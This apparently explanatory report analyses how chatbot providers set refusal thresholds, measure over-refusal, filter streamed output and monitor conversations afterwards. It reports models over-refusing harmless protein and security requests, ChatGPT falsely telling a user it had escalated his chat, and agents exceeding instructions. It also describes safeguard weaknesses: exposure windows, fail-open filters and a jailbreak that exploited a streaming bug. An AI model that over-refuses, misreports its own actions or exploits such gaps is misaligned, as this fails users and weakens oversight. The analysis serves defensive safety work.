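| Neither works | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |

A platform with these numbers should block a post if the chance of harm is above about 4.8%. A chatbot provider with neither correction should refuse a request if the chance is above about 1%, so it should refuse some requests that a platform would let through.

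But losing appeals raises the threshold, because a wrongful refusal does more damage when nobody can reverse it. A provider of private outputs should refuse more than a platform only if the platform's removals prevent a larger share of the harm than its appeals recover of the loss from wrongful blocks. Suppose a platform removes content so late that it prevents only 30% of the harm, while appeals still recover half of the loss. The platform should then block at 0.7%, and a chatbot provider, whose threshold is still 1%, should refuse slightly less than the platform does. A provider with a good appeal system can therefore justify refusing more often.

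The threshold applies to a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 outputs, 43 scored between 0.5 and 0.9, and only four of those, about 9%, were harmful. A provider has to check its scores against labelled examples before the formula is useful.

Safe completion adds a third option, a partial answer. Suppose it does 10% of the harm of a full answer and has 40% less value to a harmless user. With neither kind of correction, the provider should answer fully below about 0.4%, give the partial answer between 0.4% and 5.7%, and refuse above that. The partial answer would then replace most refusals near the 1% threshold. If it instead did 90% of the harm, as a careless high-level answer might, it would never be the best choice. In general, a partial answer is worth giving only if the share of harm it keeps and the share of value it loses add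 up to less than 100%.

*H* and *R* are value judgements, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold falls to 0.1%. If it is only ten times as bad, because the person asking has an urgent medical question and nobody else to ask, the threshold rises to 9%. Companies probably tend to set *R* too low, because a harmful answer may end up in court or in the news, whereas a person who didn't get help usually leaves.

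### How often models refuse too much

Recent benchmarks suggest that over-refusal is still common, at least in technical fields. *RefusalBench* contains 47 sets of three protein-design questions. The questions in each set share the same task but have different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Refusal rates on the 141 questions ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

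Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate. Even if it refused every question about a pathogen or toxin, it must also have refused more than 80% of those about ordinary human proteins. A low refusal rate is not necessarily better. Weidener and colleagues also sent the models 15 requests that any model should refuse, five times each. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused only one of the 75 attempts.

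A more informative measure is the refusal rate on the riskiest questions minus the rate on the harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, although six other models refused more often overall. This measure counts refusals of the riskiest questions as correct, which is debatable because the prompts presented those questions as legitimate research.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem. *CyberDualEval* (2026) asked ten models to analyse a security flaw, write a proof of concept to demonstrate it, or build a working exploit. Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every proof of concept and every exploit. The benchmark rated 157 of those proofs of concept as lower-risk. A model that helped with all the analysis and refused everything else would refuse 27% of the requests that the benchmark counts as safe. GPT-6 Astra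 came close to this, refusing only five requests for analysis.

GPT-5.6 Terra refused far less often, but it didn't distinguish well between lower and higher risk either. It refused 6 of the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept and 35 of the 273 higher-risk ones. That is a difference of 9 percentage points, and no other model had a larger one. The models seem to have refused mostly by type of task. That rule is simple and hard to get around by argument, and it does less harm if verified security professionals have another way to get help. Everyone else gets the same refusal for a lower-risk request as for a dangerous one.

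### Is a refusal a kind of prior restraint?

A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before it reaches the public. American courts in particular are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards, partly because the public never sees the speech and so cannot judge whether the authorities were right. A model's refusal to write something has the same effect, because the text never exists and neither the user nor an outsider can point to it and argue that it was harmless.

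In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) raise a related concern about lawful but controversial speech. They asked six chatbots for arguments and Facebook posts on disputed questions, such as whether transgender women should compete in women's sport. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and would often argue only one side. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call this evidence, now nearly three years old, anecdotal. They also found that chatbot companies' hate speech rules seemed stricter than those of social platforms, even though a chatbot does not automatically spread what it writes.

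The usual reply is that a company is not a government. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept that chatbot companies generally have no legal duty to protect users' free expression, and that they have expressive rights of their own. A user who is refused can still try another chatbot, a search engine or a library. *RefusalBench* supports this, since some models answered nearly all the questions that others nearly always refused. But the reply is weaker when the leading companies' models refuse the same kinds of request, as most of the closed models did in *CyberDualEval*, and it fails if a government requires the refusal.

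If the user can easily find the same information elsewhere, a wrongful refusal hurts them less, but a justified one also prevents less harm. *H* should include only the harm that the refusal would avert. If *H* and *R* both fall by half, the threshold doesn't change. A provider therefore can't defend a strict rule by saying that the information is easy to find, unless its own answer would be more dangerous than those other sources. Sometimes it would be, because a chatbot can gather scattered facts, fit them to the user's situation and help when something goes wrong.

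### OpenAI's limits of 30 October 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described training ChatGPT to distinguish news, fiction and history from real threats. In October, the company announced limits on weapons information for teens that apply even when a question appears innocent. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) noted that the announcement came amid growing scrutiny of the risks chatbots pose to young people and of companies' role in detecting threats.

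ChatGPT will become less specific about past mass attacks and the attackers, including on points anyone could look up online. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

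The last condition makes sense if OpenAI thinks it can't check the reasons people give in a private chat. But it gives a historian the same reduced answer as someone planning an attack. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10,000 people who ask for such details is planning violence, and that withholding the details stops one in 100 of those people. Each limited answer then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an attack, so the rule is worthwhile if an attack is more than about a million times as bad as the loss to one ordinary user. Many people would accept that a mass shooting is that much worse, especially as the user still gets part of an answer. But the real rates would be very hard to measure.

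OpenAI's other changes depend on the user. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. In the formula, those chats raise *p*. ChatGPT will also limit the practical information it gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even without such signs. OpenAI may believe that teenagers are more likely to misuse the information, or it may give more weight to harm involving a child, which raises *H*.

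Both rules can affect the wrong people. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or published how many adults its age prediction mistakes for teenagers. Those adults can prove their age through Persona, a verification company, but only after they have received the stricter answers.

Announcing a limit also doesn't mean that the model will keep to it. Earlier in October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covered more than 4,000 prompts that testers tried before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay as promised, but other protections failed, and some worked less well than before the launch.

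## Choose whether to hold an answer until it has been checked

Even a well-trained model sometimes writes things it should have refused to write, so providers usually also check its output. Writing and checking both take time, and the provider has to decide what the user sees in the meantime.

### Four ways to release an answer

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer, which is about 2,000 characters if a token averages four characters.

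The simplest design is to hold the whole answer. The model finishes, an output classifier scores the complete text, and the user sees all of it or none of it. This gives the classifier the most context possible. The provider can also have the model write a safer version and show that instead, which is awkward if the user has already seen half of the first version. But the user looks at a blank screen for ten seconds. Hardly any of that delay comes from the check, since the classifier in *SentGuard* (2026) took 36 milliseconds per check on average.

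Buffered release can also work one chunk at a time, holding each part of the answer until it passes a check. Microsoft does this by default for the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service collects text in a buffer and filters it, then either sends the chunk on or blocks it and returns an error. The user keeps any chunks sent before the block. If dangerous instructions become recognisable only in the third chunk, the user already has the first two.

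The model can keep writing during each check. *SentGuard* compared two versions of buffered release, with 16 chunks of about ten tokens each. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Letting it write the next chunk while the classifier checked the previous one added 36 milliseconds, because even at 160 tokens a second, a chunk took longer to write than to check.

The third design, asynchronous filtering, shows output immediately while the check runs in the background. Microsoft offers this as an alternative mode. The text streams smoothly, and if the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream and signals the app. The filter can't hide text that the app has already displayed, so the app has to do it. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers build this redaction or something similar.

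Microsoft (2023) at first offered the asynchronous mode only to approved customers for certain uses, such as summarising and search. Any customer can now turn it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Creative writing seems a doubtful example, because fiction contains a lot of violence and sex, so a late check would have more to hide.

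Some developers choose the asynchronous mode because it is faster. AI SDK's help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on users' suggestion to switch to it when text arrives slowly and in big chunks. Unless the developer also builds redaction, the filter can stop an answer but leaves the harmful part on the screen.

The fourth design holds only answers to risky requests. A fast check screens everything, and most answers stream normally. When this check finds something suspicious, the system pauses the answer for a slower check by a stronger classifier or a person.

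People can review only a tiny share of a large service's answers. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day and each reviewer can check 200. If the fast check sent 5% of answers to people, the company would need 2,500 reviewers on duty every day, and users might wait hours. If a second classifier cut that to 0.05%, 25 reviewers would be enough. Even then, the wait would be acceptable for a video or a large purchase but not for an ordinary chat. Reviewers would also read conversations that users thought of as private.

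The table compares the four designs for the 500-token answer, ignoring the time the checks take.

| Design | First text appears after | What the user sees before a successful check stops the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10 seconds | Nothing |
| Release checked chunks of 200 tokens | 4 seconds | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Show at once and hide later | Almost no time | Up to about 1,000 characters from the violation onwards, in Microsoft's version |
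| Hold only risky requests | Almost no time for most users | Whatever appeared before the fast check raised the alarm |

### How much the user sees in the exposure window

The exposure window is the amount of text or time between when harmful output appears and when the system stops or hides it. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, which appear in five seconds at 50 tokens a second. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 25 characters a second, so they read perhaps 125 of the 1,000 characters before the app hides them, but software connected to the same stream can copy them all.

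When a model writes faster, a person can read less of its text before it is hidden. At 200 tokens a second, the 1,000 characters appear in 1.25 seconds, and a person reads only about 30 of them in that time. Someone trying to collect harmful text can still record the whole stream with software, so hiding text helps most when the user didn't want it.

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter stops the answer with a flag that covers characters 65 to 1,056, almost the whole permitted window. Microsoft warns that text flagged late as protected material may fall outside its promise to protect customers against copyright claims. The guarantee also covers only what the filter detects, so a violation it misses stays on the screen.

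A 200-token buffer keeps readers from seeing any chunk that the check blocks, but it delays the first text by four seconds. Most readers wouldn't notice later delays, because the first chunk's 800 characters take about 32 seconds to read and the model needs only four seconds to write the next chunk. A designer could shorten the initial wait by releasing a first chunk of 20 tokens after 0.4 seconds and making later chunks longer. Reading those 20 tokens takes about three seconds, enough time for the model to write another 160.

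A small first chunk gives the classifier very little to judge, and harmful answers tend to start early. In the test set that *Predict, Don't React* uses, 91% of unsafe answers are unsafe from the first sentence. A short first chunk therefore needs either a good check on the prompt or a classifier that can tell from a few words whether an answer will become harmful.

How much a four-second delay matters also depends on the product. Reasoning models work through a problem before they show an answer, and someone who has waited half a minute may not mind four more seconds. In a quick exchange about dinner, the same delay would make the chatbot seem broken.

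### Is the wait worth it?

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 in every million answers are harmful and the check catches 95 of them. With asynchronous filtering, up to 95 users see part of a harmful answer before it disappears. A four-second buffer could prevent this, but the million users would wait a total of 4 million seconds (about 46 days), or nearly 12 hours for each exposure prevented.

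With a 20-token first chunk, the figure falls to about 70 minutes if the check still catches as many answers in time, which it may not. Holding only risky requests reduces the waiting further. If the fast check pauses 5.5% of answers for one second each, and these include 90 of the 95, users wait about ten minutes in total for each exposure prevented.

A delay totalling twelve hours across tens of thousands of people seems reasonable if it keeps encouragement to commit suicide from one person in danger, but it is too long if it only prevents a glimpse of a rude joke. The kind of harm also affects how much stopping an answer partway through achieves. Cutting a model off halfway through a long set of instructions may remove most of their value, but a cruel sentence has done its harm once somebody has read it. A provider could therefore use asynchronous filtering for most subjects and buffer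 the answer when the conversation concerns self-harm.

### How a check judges unfinished text

All the designs except the first require judging part of an answer. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a suspicious opening may lead to a harmless ending, while harmful intent may become clear only late in the text.

The crude approach is to repeatedly run a classifier trained on complete answers as the text grows. *From Judgment to Interference* argues that this wastes computation, because the classifier processes the same words each time. The approach also tends to stop harmful answers late, because the classifier is more accurate when it has more of the answer. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers for partial answers, in at least three ways.

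One way is to label individual tokens as harmful or harmless. *From Judgment to Interference* introduces FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and uses it to train the Streaming Content Monitor. To make the labels, the researchers had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or harmless, then labelled the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) in the harmful sentences as harmful. They tried two more sophisticated methods first, but neither gave reasonable labels.

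The monitor learns to score individual tokens and whole responses at the same time. Training penalises it for scoring a response as harmful without also scoring at least one token as harmful. This gives the token scores some information about how the answer will continue. After training, only the token scores determine when the monitor stops the model.

It achieved a macro F1 score above 0.95 using, on average, the first 18% of a response. F1 combines the share of harmful cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and the macro version averages this over harmful and harmless responses. The score is impressive, but harmful responses in the dataset average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. That is still a lot of text to show someone if the response isn't held back.

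The labels are also rough. In a harmful sentence about stealing a car, "car" counts as a harmful word. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses in FineHarm came from harmless prompts, so the result provides little evidence about cases where someone asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer.

A second approach is to find the first point at which a response becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that checks the user's prompt and then labels every token of the response as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. One component is trained for prompts and another for responses. The model is meant to react once the text has become unsafe, so a user who sees each token immediately will already have seen some unsafe text.

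A third approach is to forecast. *Predict, Don't React* introduces StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be, given what the model has written so far:

*V*(*x*, *y*) = E[*O*(*x*, *y* + *z*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text so far and *z* is a possible continuation. *O* is a safety judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and E means the average over plausible continuations. To produce training data, the researchers had four language models each continue a partial answer four times. Another classifier scored the 16 results, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score.

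Suppose an answer begins "The first thing you need is", and four of the 16 continuations score 1 while the others score 0. The target is the average, 0.25, so StreamGuard should probably let the answer continue. If the next few words make the purpose clear and 15 continuations score 1, the target rises to 0.94. StreamGuard can then stop the answer before the model has written anything harmful in itself. StreamGuard was trained to estimate the average directly, so it doesn't need to generate continuations while somebody is waiting.

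### What the streaming tests found

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard, which they developed, on 813 unsafe responses from a benchmark made by the Qwen team. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence, and measured false positives on a separate set of benign responses that resemble unsafe ones. The table gives the results for the largest version of each system.

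| | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard trained on the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 responses, compared with about 64 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, at almost the same false positive rate. In the last row, StreamGuard was trained on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average. It then caught more harmful responses but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Choosing a blocking threshold involves the same trade-off, but here it comes from the training data.

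If text is shown as it is generated, a stop can count as "on time" even when the user has already read an entire unsafe sentence. The researchers chose this standard because the benchmark marks sentences rather than exact tokens, and the start of an unsafe sentence is often harmless. To keep the sentence off the screen, a provider would need a buffer at least one sentence long.

StreamGuard was also trained on continuations scored by a Qwen3Guard model, so it had partly learned the Qwen team's idea of harm before it was tested on that team's benchmark. It might do less well under a provider's own rules.

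A newer test shows how much the results depend on where the threshold is set. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tests ToRA, a streaming check that needs little compute and is designed for models people run locally, on the same 813 responses. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, ToRA caught 83.6% and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7%. In the StreamGuard paper, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught about 92%. The two papers measured false alarms and set thresholds differently, so their percentages shouldn't be ranked together.

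ToRA was quicker, with a median delay of 5 tokens after the unsafe text began, compared with 7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. With thresholds that allowed only 1% false alarms, the delays rose to about 8 tokens for ToRA and about 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. *Run One, Get Two* notes that part of the difference may come from the stopping rules, because Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row and ToRA needs only one.

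At 50 tokens a second, 17 tokens take a third of a second. A buffer that long would be barely noticeable, but because 17 tokens is the median delay, it would cover only about half of the responses that the check catches. A designer needs to know the delay for the slowest 5% or 1% and set the buffer accordingly.

The checks seem fast enough for live use. In *Predict, Don't React*, the guard models took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a model writing 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token.

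### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had a model generate examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs.

The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the stream if its score passes a threshold. Because a stopped answer does not resume, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. The researchers therefore gradually shifted training from the score at each token towards the highest score up to that point.

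The researchers tested the system on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Adding classifiers raised the share that Claude blocked from 14% to more than 95%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The paper's best-known result comes from a different version, a prototype that people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The usable version passed its tests, but those were all automated.

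One participant in that trial seemed to have succeeded, but a software error had let users receive up to 128 tokens (about 500 characters) after the classifier raised a flag. A provider therefore needs to test the whole route from the classifier's decision to the user's screen, because even an accurate classifier is of little use if the answer keeps streaming after a flag.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a single system that did well on both security and usability. The system evaluates the output together with the prompt. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that scores the main model's internal state, as one version of PGuard does, and so adds almost no computation. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the final score combines the two with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

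Any check on partial text faces the difficulty that a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless paragraph. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's estimate towards 50%. The researchers gave the most weight to tokens where the probe was confident of harm, so it could rate the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

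In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate should be lower than 0.05%. The classifiers needed 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier pair. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

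This is the best public evidence that checking an answer as it streams can be strict without using much compute. However, it covers a narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. A filter for self-harm or harassment has to separate harmful from harmless answers on subjects people discuss every day, so it would probably flag many more harmless ones. The probe on its own also flagged more benign scientific requests than the larger classifiers did. The live trial counted what the system flagged, so estimating what it missed takes other methods.

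### How OpenAI blocks answers from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses the fourth design for some of the most dangerous subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes it. A user with an innocent question may see only a short pause.

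OpenAI limits this pause to higher-risk uses. A broader two-stage system scans all conversations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its second stage is a reasoning model, and the system blocks answers that this model rates as high-risk. Vetted researchers and security professionals can apply for looser limits on some of this work.

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards before release. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. That may be a good trade for weapons-related biology, but a student or laboratory worker would notice the extra refusals. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the filter alone.

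OpenAI thinks there is probably a broadly effective way around the safeguards of any model of this kind, so filters can make misuse harder and rarer but can't rule it out.

### What happens when the filter breaks

A provider also has to decide what to do if the check crashes or takes too long. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the answer then goes out unfiltered, with an error message in the response. Microsoft advises developers to look for this message, and those who don't may never know that some answers went unchecked.

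Releasing unchecked text when the filter returns an error keeps the service running, which is sensible for a tool that summarises invoices. An app for teenagers should probably treat the error as a failed check and withhold the answer, or send the request to a model with stricter training. If a provider buffers every chunk but releases unchecked text whenever its filter is overloaded, its safeguard is weaker than the design suggests, especially when the service is busiest.

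### Images, video and speech

Holding the output is easiest for images. An image generator usually delivers a finished file after several seconds, so a check that takes a fraction of a second hardly lengthens the wait. Any rough previews shown during generation need a check too.

Video takes longer to check, but users already expect to wait for it. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. Checking one frame per second requires only ten checks but could miss something that appears for half a second. The sound needs a separate check, and so do the pictures and sound together, because harmless pictures can accompany a threatening voice. A provider can easily hold a clip for another minute, so it has little excuse for showing the clip before checking it.

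Speech is harder to make safe than text because an app can't hide a sentence that the user has already heard. Microsoft's two streaming modes cover only text, and the asynchronous mode is tolerable only because the app can redact text it has already shown. A voice assistant should therefore check every sentence before speaking it.

A model can write text much faster than a voice can speak it. At 150 words a minute, a voice speaks about 2.5 words a second, while a model generating 50 tokens a second writes around 37. If the assistant writes text first and then converts it to speech, it can write and check the next few sentences while speaking the first, so only the first sentence causes a noticeable pause. Some models generate sound directly, and checking only a transcript of their speech would miss a mocking tone or an imitation of somebody's voice.

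### Agents that send, buy and delete

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending emails or changing files, as well as writing answers. A late check is even less useful for an agent than for a chat, because the agent may already have emailed a stranger or spent the user's money.

For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor alongside the agent that looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring private data or deleting things without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring requires a lot of computation. The monitor can pause or end the task if it detects a serious problem, but it works asynchronously, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some tasks that developers run through OpenAI's API, because nothing in the requests links them into one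 conversation.

The monitor can interrupt legitimate work too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that false alarms could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Users may be able to review the action and continue in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but OpenAI says the task will stop in other products.

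An app should hold only the steps that the user can't easily undo. An agent can search for flights without waiting, and it can edit a document if the app keeps the old version. Before the agent buys the ticket, sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file, the app should run a blocking check and ask the user to confirm. The request should give the recipient, the amount or the file name, because people who see a vague "Continue?" twenty times a day will stop reading it.

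Asking users to confirm actions protects them from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a user who intends harm. Someone who has asked an agent to send threats will approve each message. The blocking check therefore has to evaluate the action itself, and the user's approval shouldn't be able to override it.

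## Monitor conversations after the answer has been delivered

People often come back to a subject for days or weeks before they act on it. A provider that keeps a log can notice this and intervene, or tell someone who can help, even though it can't undo an answer the user has read.

### What a provider can still do

The mildest response is to change later answers. ChatGPT's safety summaries do this by keeping notes on one conversation that can make the model more careful in later ones. OpenAI tested whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between chats with or without them. It may extend the method, now used for suicide and violence, to biology and cybersecurity.

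The provider can also end the chat. Reuters reported that ChatGPT will be able to do this when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Ending the chat stops the model from helping to develop a violent fantasy in more detail, but it can also leave a disturbed person alone with the fantasy. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be about to hurt themselves or somebody else. Anthropic's rule seems better for a person in crisis, who may have nobody else to talk to, but OpenAI's makes more sense once the model's replies are contributing to the danger.

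Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning the user, rather than acting on the output. OpenAI can extend a ban to a person's other accounts, and it tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal. A ban makes further misuse harder, but the provider can no longer monitor someone it was worried about, and that person can switch to another chatbot.

Sometimes another person is better placed to help. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but if OpenAI's software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify them by email, text message or push notification. In April 2026, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact as well. An alert is useful only if every step before it works. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered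 a report that found those steps had not worked.

The most serious response is a referral, which means passing a user's conversation to the police or another authority.

### From flag to action

Most reviews start with software. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, the technique behind PhotoDNA. A classifier that scores each message as it arrives adds almost no delay, while one that runs nightly on the day's log can flag a message up to a day late. Some warning signs also appear only as a pattern across several conversations, so no system can flag them after the first.

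A slower model can then read the flagged conversation in context and discard the obvious mistakes. This probably takes seconds or minutes.

Next, a trained reviewer looks at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. At OpenAI, the reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or send the case on for closer review. Reading enough context can take a long time. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined the chats in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, over nearly a month, that the world's fate depended on him. The chats contain more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers therefore have to rely on extracts or summaries, which may leave out the message that explains the rest.

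Most of the delay probably comes from the queue. Suppose software sends 2,900 conversations a day to a team that can review 2,500. The backlog grows by 400 a day, and after a month a new case waits nearly five days unless someone moves it forward. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with millions of messages. A provider should therefore rank its queue by urgency, as Meta does, so that reviewers see a conversation that mentions "tonight" before one that mentions "one day".

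If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. A ban can then take effect immediately. A referral takes longer to have an effect, because the authority that receives it has to find the person and decide what to do, and may first have to pass the case to another country.

A review can also begin with a report from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts on social media and led OpenAI to ban a cluster of accounts. In both cases, people outside OpenAI saw what the users did with the results, though not the chats themselves. This restores some of the outside reporting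 that is lost when output is generated privately, but only for output that somebody publishes or sends.

Users can also report a chat, if they know how. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation and that his distress had set off an internal alarm. The news site Futurism explained that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review. A provider should give users a report button that starts a review, and train the model to direct people to it instead of claiming to have filed the report itself. Adler also ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so a detector might have caught the problem weeks earlier.

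### When almost every flag is wrong

Very few conversations reveal a real danger, and this makes even an accurate detector wrong most of the time. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100 million conversations are truly dangerous. A detector has 95% recall, meaning that it catches 95% of them, and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 dangerous conversations correctly:

1,000 × 0.95 = 950

It also flags about 100,000 harmless ones:

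99,999,000 × 0.001 = 99,999

Only 950 of the 100,949 flags (0.9%) are correct. If a reviewer can assess 100 conversations a day, checking every flagged conversation would take about 1,000 days of work.

In a second stage, a reasoning model reads each flagged conversation, keeping 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly keeping 2% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then read the conversations that remain, confirming 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirming 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are also invented.

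| After | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| First detector | 950 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Model review | 903 | 2,000 | 31% |
| Human review | 812 | 40 | 95% |

The second stage cuts the human work from about 1,000 days to 29, but it also misses 47 dangerous conversations. The reviewers miss about 90 more. In total, the system misses 188 of the original 1,000 dangerous conversations.

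The second stage helps this much only if it avoids the first detector's mistakes. If both models tend to mistake crime fiction for real plans, the second might keep 20% of the harmless conversations instead of 2%. Only 4% of the cases that reach reviewers would then be dangerous. Of the cases left after human review, 67% would be dangerous, so one in three of the people the company considered reporting would be harmless. The same percentages result if the second stage works as planned but only 100 of the 100 million conversations are dangerous. Nobody knows the true number, partly because someone who wrote about an attack but never carried one out may or may not have meant it.

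A provider should therefore match each response to how sure it is at that stage. After the first flag, it can make the next answer more careful or show a crisis line number, since this does little harm to the roughly 100,000 people who didn't need it. If it banned users after model review, it would ban more than two harmless users for every dangerous one. Only the last stage comes close to justifying a call to the police, and even then the system would report 40 harmless people.

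Waiting for more certainty also delays the response. Responses that take little effort can happen within seconds, when the provider knows least, while a referral has to wait for the slowest steps. If a user writes that they have a gun and are leaving the house, the provider may have to assign a person to the case immediately and accept a greater chance of being wrong.

### Reports of child abuse material

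Known images of child sexual abuse are a much easier case. A hash match is almost never wrong, and possessing the file is a crime whatever the user planned to do with it, so reviewers don't need to guess at intentions.

American law requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The reports contained only 126,226 pieces of content, so at least a few hundred presumably concerned something other than a file, such as what a user had written.

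A newly generated image has no match in a database of known images, so a classifier has to judge it, and the base-rate problem returns in a milder form. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for investigators. It also announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help, which can reach someone before there is anything to report.

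### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, the person who became the prime suspect had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system flagged the chats, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw warning signs and considered telling the police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

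OpenAI banned the account that June. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

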